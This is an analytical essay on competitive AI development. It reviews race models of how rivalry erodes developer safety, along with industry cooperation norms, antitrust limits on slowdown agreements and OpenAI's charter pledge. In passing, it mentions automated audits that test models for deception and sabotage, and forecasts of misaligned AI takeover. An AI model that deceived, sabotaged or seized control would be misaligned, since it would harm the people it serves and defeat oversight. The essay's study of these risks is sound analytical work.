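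Rival companies can open up to each other more safely in small steps than all at once. If each reveals a little and then waits for the other to do the same, neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. Trust can grow this way, but it can also break down, because a company that visibly loses trust in the other gives it a reason to do the same.

These strategies follow from the game, but the paper doesn't test them. They seem most useful where developers already want to be careful and mainly doubt that their rivals will be. In the original game, where a developer does better by being careless even if its rival is careful, only the strategies that change the payoffs would help.

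### Hard cases

A developer with no rivals is neither competing nor cooperating. It has no competitive pressure to hurry, but the lack of rivals doesn't give it a reason to be careful, and it is still dangerous if it is careless. Askell and colleagues expect that a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as far as regulators, liability law and customers gave it reason to. A permanent monopoly would weaken the pressure from customers, because they couldn't leave.

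Friendly developers may be careful without any agreement. Suppose that each developer in the original game values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own. Against a careful rival, being careful is worth 6 + 6*w* and being careless is worth 8. Against a careless rival, being careful is worth 8*w* and being careless is worth 2 + 2*w*. In both cases, being careful is better once *w* is above one-third. These developers have no binding limits, but they aren't competing dangerously, because neither gains much by beating the other. However, their restraint could end when a new chief executive takes over or a less friendly company catches up.

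Members of an alliance can cooperate with one another while competing with outsiders. If three companies adopt common safety tests and pool their computers to beat a fourth, they no longer have a reason to undercut one another. But the pooled computers may speed up the race with the fourth company, and the three might even agree to relax their tests together if it pulled ahead. The same would be true of an alliance of states racing another state. Anyone who calls development cooperative therefore has to say who is cooperating with whom.

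Sharing information is only part of cooperation, because publishing findings doesn't commit developers to any limits. Publishing safety methods makes it easier for every developer to be careful, but publishing ways to make models more capable helps followers catch up, and Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make the collective action problem worse. In the 2013 race model mentioned earlier, knowing more about one another's capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. Some findings would also help people misuse AI. Developers can avoid much of this trouble by sharing safety methods but not capabilities work, as Bengio proposes.

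### Development norms

Development norms are shared expectations about how developers should behave, including what they publish. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of such concerns, and shared it with a small number of research partners.

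Other norms concern testing and accidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for companies to work together. They can test one another's models, since one company may notice a danger that another has missed. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot of this in 2025. Companies can also report accidents and near misses to one another, so that each can learn from the others' failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. But Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether companies report the incidents that matter.

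The most ambitious norm is to help a leading project instead of racing it. OpenAI wrote in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

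If rivals believed this pledge, it could reduce the pressure on everyone. A careful leader would have less reason to fear that OpenAI would overtake it by cutting back on safety, and OpenAI would have a way to leave the race while still serving its mission. But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close to AGI and safe enough to deserve help. Most of the evidence on both questions would be inside the rival company, and OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to answer no.

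The pledge's current status is unclear, which makes it harder for a rival to decide how much to rely on it. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that it doesn't mention stepping aside. The statement instead says that OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't necessarily withdraw it, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the pledge intact. OpenAI's *Our principles* promises transparency about when, how and why the company's principles change.

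A norm that everyone endorses may still fail without verification, because cheating can benefit a developer when nobody is likely to notice. The same is true of treaties between states. Verification also lets honest developers prove that they are honest.

Two older industries offer some evidence that norms work better when backed by inspectors and penalties. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider self-regulation more successful in US nuclear power than in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The nuclear industry's own inspection body has an agreement with the government regulator, which can monitor the program and impose real penalties. The chemical program had no such arrangement. The industries differ in many other ways, so these two cases can't establish that oversight explains the difference.

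In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but there was no system for verifying compliance, and no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the companies' lack of confidence that others would follow. That is probably only part of the reason, because a company that saw no need for a pause would have kept going even if it had trusted its rivals to pause.

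### Competition law

Companies that want to cooperate may have trouble doing so legally. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, describe a tension between cooperation, which can make AI safer, and competition law, which is meant to protect rivalry between companies.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

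The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. Each could instead sign a separate contract with an auditor that tests models and tells companies when to stop. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, which carries the most risk, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement to restrict competition.

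AI companies that cooperate to improve safety may still be liable under antitrust law. The Supreme Court has rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers may advise against cooperating just to avoid years of litigation.

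Legal uncertainty seems to affect even modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Companies have an interest in blaming the law when they don't cooperate, so the report is weaker evidence than a safety project that lawyers had stopped.

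In September 2026, after the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under antitrust law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their case relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied that the work could begin without one. The subscribers use both statements as evidence that the companies knew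 the legal risk and went ahead.

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks the combination would protect established companies from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because rules that only a large company can afford to follow would keep out smaller ones.

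The government can permit some cooperation without a general antitrust exemption. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge their plan. According to ProMarket, the department issued several such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter makes federal action much less likely, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition.

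Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law instead of conspiring with its rivals. With real penalties, the law could also work like the fine in the game, making care worthwhile even for a company that distrusts its competitors. The law would do much less to reassure American companies about developers in countries without one.

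## How rivalry can reduce safety: the basic race model

In the game that Askell and colleagues describe, a developer is either careful or careless. An older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), lets each developer choose how careful to be, so it can be used to calculate how much safety a race removes. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* began as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several newer models of AI races extend it or change one of its assumptions.

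### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A weaker team can therefore win by being less careful. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The loser's greater care makes no difference, because only the winner builds an AI.

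A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. A disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed.)

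In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or simply because the new technology would make the loser much less secure. They doubt that even bitter rivals would cut many corners to build a next-generation fighter jet, since losing that race would do relatively little harm.

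### Why the leader cuts its safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the follower's average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can undercut the leader. It has to make up the whole lead by being less careful, so its safety must be just below *s* − Δ, and its average payoff is just below *s* − Δ too.

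Undercutting is better for the follower if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader is more careful than Δ/*e*, it loses the race. Being less careful adds risk with no benefit, because the leader would already win at Δ/*e*. So the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, a leader that chose a safety of 0.8 would let the follower win with a safety just under 0.6. The follower's expected payoff would then be nearly 0.6, compared with 0.48 if it lost. If the leader chooses 0.5, the follower gets about 0.3 either way and has no reason to lower its safety to win. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. But if the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete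 safety and still win.

The leader takes a risk only because the follower is willing to take one. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that the follower chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, this is 0.3, just low enough for the follower to overtake if the leader became any more careful. The follower never builds an AI, but its presence close behind makes disaster possible where success would otherwise be certain. This formalizes the point that a leader's care may depend on how close its rivals are.

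Without the follower, the leader would choose complete safety and get a payoff of 1. With the follower, the leader gets 0.5 and the follower gets 0.3. If the leader could be completely safe and still win, both would be better off, with the follower getting 0.6. But the follower could then do even better by choosing a safety level just under 0.8 and winning. An agreement would therefore have to bind the follower, even though the danger comes from the leader's AI.

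### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case, which they call public information, with two others. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, teams don't know even their own capability. A team can be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard it is to build AI or which approach will work.

To compare the cases, the model gives each of *n* teams a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The no-information case is the easiest to solve. If all the teams choose the same safety *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance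 when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Its own capability, *c* | *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

These formulas for the chance of disaster hold while *µ* is too small for any team to choose complete safety. For larger values, the paper has separate formulas that allow for the cap at 1. Together they give these average chances of disaster:

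| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information about rivals' capabilities can raise the danger because teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety. Suppose *µ* is 3, enmity is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 2.90 and 2.89. If each knows only its own capability, both think they are probably ahead, and both choose complete safety. If they learn each other's capabilities, the leader's safety falls to 0.01, and a disaster is almost certain.

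Under private information, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. Under public information, the winner is dangerous if the best two teams are close. As *µ* grows, the probability that every team is weak shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ, while the probability that the best two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/*µ*.

Teams are sometimes safer when they know more, although the paper's abstract says that danger increases the more they know. With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 42% with public information and 56% with private information, as the body of the paper acknowledges. A weak team that knows only its own capability may take a risk to beat a rival that is even weaker. If it knew how far ahead it was, it could be more careful. The no-information case is the only one that is never more dangerous than the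 others.

The result also depends on the team with the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only if a small lead in the score is very likely to decide the race. In one of their simulations, the ranking reverses when a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. When luck matters more than that, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning too little for close rivals to take large risks.

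Their historical examples include both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth, so its mistake can't fully explain the buildup.

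Secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement, and an agreement might reduce the danger much more than ignorance would. Armstrong and colleagues mention this drawback only in a footnote.

### Skill and the number of teams

The maximum capability *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team that abandons all precautions makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap in capability. If *µ* is 0.1, abandoning them gains the team ten times that gap, so almost any team can win by being reckless enough. As *µ* approaches 0, the teams take no precautions.

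A higher *µ* always makes the race safer in this model. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change *µ*, because it depends mainly on the technology, but they suggest favoring research approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage. They think more can be done to reduce enmity, for instance by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Under public information, the average gap between the best two teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams are added. With a *µ* of 3, it falls from 1 with two teams to 0.5 with five. Under private information, adding teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot. With a *µ* of 10 and an enmity of 1, five teams are slightly safer than two because five teams are less likely to all be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita,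 Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar danger for a different reason, concluding that firms put more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when more of them share it.

### What the conclusions depend on

This model is winner-takes-all only when enmity is 1, although people often describe it that way in general. It always assumes a single finish line, after which the losers never build an AI, and the conclusion that only the winner's safety matters depends on this assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a race in which the loser's safety affects the chance of disaster, and find that both sides are less careful because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A real race without a finish line could therefore be more dangerous than the basic model implies. However, if coming first brings little lasting power, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, then enmity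 is lower and the leader can be more careful.

The main conclusion, that rivalry reduces safety, depends on safety measures slowing development, which they sometimes clearly do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

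Some safety work also helps a company compete, though. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has encouraged companies to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behavior. He cites an automated auditor that tests models for deception, sabotage and other failures. Misbehavior in these tests fell substantially over 2025, even as models became more capable. Companies will do such work in any race, so the race model exaggerates the danger if it treats all safety work as a handicap. The model still applies to precautions beyond those that help a company compete, and OpenAI's pause seems to have been one of these. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue in much more capable models.

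The model also assumes that each unit of *s* always lowers a developer's score by one unit. If research halved that loss, a follower would gain half as much speed by dropping its precautions, and the leader could be twice as safe, up to the maximum of 1. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which competition can cancel this benefit entirely. There, a riskier system is also more valuable if it works, so developers may respond to the research by pushing performance further. Safety research always helps in that model if developers have already pushed performance as far as is practical.

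Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't slow down after a warning sign or punish a rival for cutting corners. The information result is especially sensitive to this assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy can make restraint harder to sustain when rivals can respond to one another over time. The basic model alone is therefore not enough to conclude that AI companies should hide their progress.

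Finally, a disaster gives every team the same payoff of 0. This shared loss restrains the follower, which can win only by making a disaster more likely for itself as well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a setback falls only on the developer that ignored safety, so its rivals have less to fear from its recklessness. But a shared loss doesn't guarantee restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe enters every developer's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so developers don't become more cautious as the possible catastrophe gets worse. The risk doesn't cancel out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team's own choice of safety changes the chance of disaster.

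*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to harm a state more than winning would benefit it, and presents this as a departure from the basic model. But the basic model can already represent this, because making disaster worse has the same effect as lowering the enmity between the teams. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a win is worth 1 gives an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). If losing safely is worth nothing (*W* = 1) and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 9), enmity is only 0.1, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe. Other changes in the paper do alter the result. One is that states can only pause or race, and in some conditions this choice is a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on trust.

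The basic model leaves out disagreement about how bad a disaster would be. If the teams had different enmities, the follower's enmity would limit how safe the leader could be, because the leader would have to take enough risk to stop the follower from overtaking it by being less safe. A leader that dreaded a disaster would still have to take large risks if its follower was less worried. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will choose less safety when competing against an autocracy than against another democracy.

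## How the number of developers and the size of the prize affect risk

In the basic race model, an extra team usually adds danger because it narrows the gap between the best two teams. Each new team in the model brings its own capability, but a new company in the real industry may have to take chips and engineers from existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore study what happens when more companies share the same resources.

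### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Each company in this model divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes "doom" (an existential catastrophe) but delays its arrival. When more companies share the same total resources, they shift some from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

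More competitors can give each company more reason to spend on speed and less reason to spend on safety. Suppose the industry spends 100 units on speed, and each company's chance of coming first equals its share of those units. If two companies spend 50 each, one more unit raises a company's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points. If ten companies spend 10 each, the same unit adds about 0.9 points. The gain is smaller with two companies because the extra unit also raises the total, which reduces the share that a company's existing 50 units make up. If only the winner's precautions matter, a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning has only a one-in-ten chance that its safety spending will be of use.

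### The critical market size

When enough companies compete, they race so carelessly that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the company that achieves it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number at which this happens the critical market size. Companies still race above this size, even though they expect to be worse off. With fewer companies, each expects to benefit from achieving AGI despite the risk of catastrophe.

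UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose that a catastrophe is worth −100 to a company, winning safely is worth 50 and losing safely is worth 0. Five equal companies are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%, which would fall to 39% if one of them left. Even a company that was sure to win would expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. With a one-in-five chance of winning, a company that stays in the race expects −34, but one that leaves expects −39. Each company therefore does better by staying, even though all five would prefer that nobody built AGI.

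This gives companies a selfish motive to ask for regulation, since limits on all of them would relieve the pressure on each to keep up. It also means that a chief executive who warns about AI while building it quickly may be sincere in doing both.

When every company gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. Doom becomes less likely if the market is below the critical size, because the companies put enough of the extra resources into safety, but more likely if the market is above it. A government that restricts chips could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. The researchers also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private companies might respond by being more careful.

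I am wary of applying this advice directly. The critical size must depend on how much companies value AGI and how well safety spending works, and nobody has good measurements of either. If a government misjudged which side of the threshold it was on, its policy would do harm.

### When two rivals are the worst case

An earlier paper by one of the three researchers, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. It finds that two competitors are more dangerous than one, but that adding more beyond two makes each competitor less reckless.

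In this model, every player builds a working technology and then competes with it. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the least restricted technology determines the risk. A player that is more careful than its least careful rival can loosen its restrictions to match that rival's, which improves its chance of winning without adding risk. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and the player that values victory most relative to survival determines how reckless they can be.

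Polborn's historical example is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that. He later said he would go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. In the model, even a limit that strict does not lower the risk once a rival accepts a higher one.

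When there are many players, a small improvement rarely changes who wins. With *N* equal players, a small proportional gain in strength raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The harm from a catastrophe hardly changes with *N*, as long as the players value winning much less than surviving. As the number of players grows, the benefit of taking a risk to get ahead therefore shrinks faster than the harm that deters it.

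The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what happens to existing companies when another one enters. In Polborn's model, they keep all their strength. When companies share a fixed pool of resources, each one gets smaller, so an extra unit of speed is a larger proportional gain for it. The fixed pool better describes a new company that outbids the others for scarce chips, while one that builds its own data centers with new money is closer to Polborn's case. The models also treat safety differently, since a player in Polborn's model that goes further than the rest raises the risk to itself no matter who wins.

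Polborn also considers how decisive a technological lead is. If a slightly stronger technology almost guarantees victory, everyone drops all restraint, even if they care far more about surviving than about winning.

### Adding time to the race

These models say little about how long a race takes or how much danger each month of delay would remove. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model of the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. It works as follows:

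1. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on capabilities. Safety gets 5%. The company chooses the share for capability research, and customers get the rest. A larger research share ends the takeoff period sooner.
2. Hazard has two parts. One is a state risk, which lasts as long as the company's AI is at a dangerous level. The other is a step risk from each advance in capability. Both fall as safety researchers learn more.
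3. A catastrophe at any company destroys what every company hoped to gain. With three companies, each one's AI contributes a third of the industry's hazard.
4. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps some value, *B*, and one company also wins a prize worth 3*B*. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

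Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves people exposed to dangerous AI for longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes only the benefit, and its probability of a safe AGI approaches certainty if developers wait long enough. In Gan's model, extra delay eventually stops being worthwhile.

### The two reasons for excess speed

Even for an industry acting as one, delay reduces the value of the rewards by postponing them. Gan puts this loss at 0.25% per month. If one rule bound all the companies, they should accept another month of delay whenever it raised the chance of survival by more than 0.25% of its current level.

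A company acting alone needs a much larger safety benefit to justify waiting. Another month of delay reduces its expected gain by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from postponing its rewards and 2.5% from lower odds of winning the first-mover prize. But slowing one company of three removes only a third as much danger as slowing all three. The extra month is therefore worth it to the company only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

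The factor of three reflects the hazard externality, the danger that one company's speed creates for everyone else. A company that slows down protects its rivals' future profits as well as its own, but it considers only its own when choosing its speed. This externality would make companies hurry even if arriving first earned them nothing extra.

Gan calculates what would happen if one or both of these reasons disappeared:

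| Situation | Gain in survival that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing without a reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when the three companies race and 69 months under the common rule. Spending 0.06% of computing power on research still allows progress, because Gan assumes that the companies' computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, that share would exceed all the computing power the companies had at the start.

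The common rule maximizes the companies' combined payoff, so it doesn't require them to be public-spirited. It doesn't count what the rest of humanity would lose in a catastrophe, and a rule that did could be even stricter.

Much of the benefit comes from the length of the delay. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the companies spend 7.7% on research and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. Raising the share spent on safety helps less than it might, because companies respond by going faster. When 25% goes to safety, racing companies put the remaining 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule.

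Better safety methods have a similar drawback, because racing companies would respond by spending more on capability research. If safety research became 25% more productive, the danger would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% with the extra capability spending.

### More companies and bigger prizes

Gan's model can also show what happens when the number of companies or the prize changes:

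| Change from the baseline | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (three companies, prize of 3*B*) | 50% | 75% |
| Two companies | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 81% |
| Prize of *B* | 8% | 49% |
| Prize of 9*B* | 95% | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 81% |

Several rows have the same result because a company that already spends 95% on research can't go any faster. The other 5% goes to safety.

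New companies in this model bring their own computing power, as in Polborn's, but here they make the race worse. Each one is another rival to take the prize from, and each is also assumed to reduce the share of the industry's hazard that comes from any single company. If each company's AI instead stays equally dangerous regardless of how many companies there are, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens after that. Total risk still rises with each added company, at least up to five, because there are more dangerous systems.

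In these models, adding a second developer to a market with one increases the danger, but the effect of adding a fifth differs between models. Their results on the prize are much more consistent. A larger prize, or one that depends more on a small lead, makes developers less careful in Gan's model, and greater decisiveness has the same effect in Polborn's. Measures that make second place more rewarding, such as an agreement to share profits, therefore seem more likely to reduce risk than trying to find the right number of companies.

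### How much the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan's figures are illustrative, and the model mostly takes the racing results as inputs. Gan assumes that takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and that this creates a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model then calculates how strongly arriving early must affect the odds of winning for companies to choose that 50% share. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan estimates the benefit of delay using the group's judgment that the risk would be 40% under stricter safety rules.

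If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The reduction is still large, but it is 21 percentage points rather than 69. Gan takes the 25% from a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and treats it as a cautious lower figure.

The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which of the two reasons for speed is removed first. In the 75% case, removing the reward for speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the reward then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm from its speed is three times as responsive to any reward for speed.

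Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide the gap between the two reasons, but neither average measures how much rivalry contributes to risk in the real industry. It seems more informative that companies use only a few percent of their computing power for research when they have just one of the reasons, and half when they have both.

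The calibration fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, which is plausible because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. In such cases, 50% is not a stable choice for racing companies, whatever the reward for arriving early. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is worse and delay is worth less. A company whose rivals spend 50% would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. If Gan keeps the original reward instead of recalculating it, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff go as fast as they can, so the failure is no reason to think that a short takeoff would be calmer.

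The same problem arises if state risk makes up more than about 79% of the total hazard, or if the risk after a year's pause would still be above about 49%, because delay then adds too little safety. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The companies then have so little to fear that impatience and the hazard externality alone push them past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe, although these aren't specifically about development at full speed.

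Gan also lets each company choose its research share only once, so a company can't react if a rival pulls ahead. Serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a company that could choose its safety share would move all the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety, which no real company would do. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share, but a model that included revenue might give different speeds.

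### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, both reasons for speed disappear either under a common rule or if every company immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. With full publication, the companies would all work at the same frontier, and a discovery by one would bring every company's arrival forward by the same amount. Nobody could get ahead, so research would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize.

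The hazard externality disappears when companies share every finding. When they work separately, a company gets the whole benefit of its own faster progress but bears only a third of the harm. Under full sharing, its research has only a third as much effect on the date it reaches AGI, so it gets only a third of the benefit as well. It then weighs benefit against harm as the whole industry would, and has no reason to go faster than the common rule.

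This seems to contradict the advice to share safety methods but keep capabilities work private, so that followers don't catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, complete and immediate sharing means there is no leader. Partial sharing could combine the disadvantages of both approaches, because followers would be close behind and the prize would still be worth racing for.

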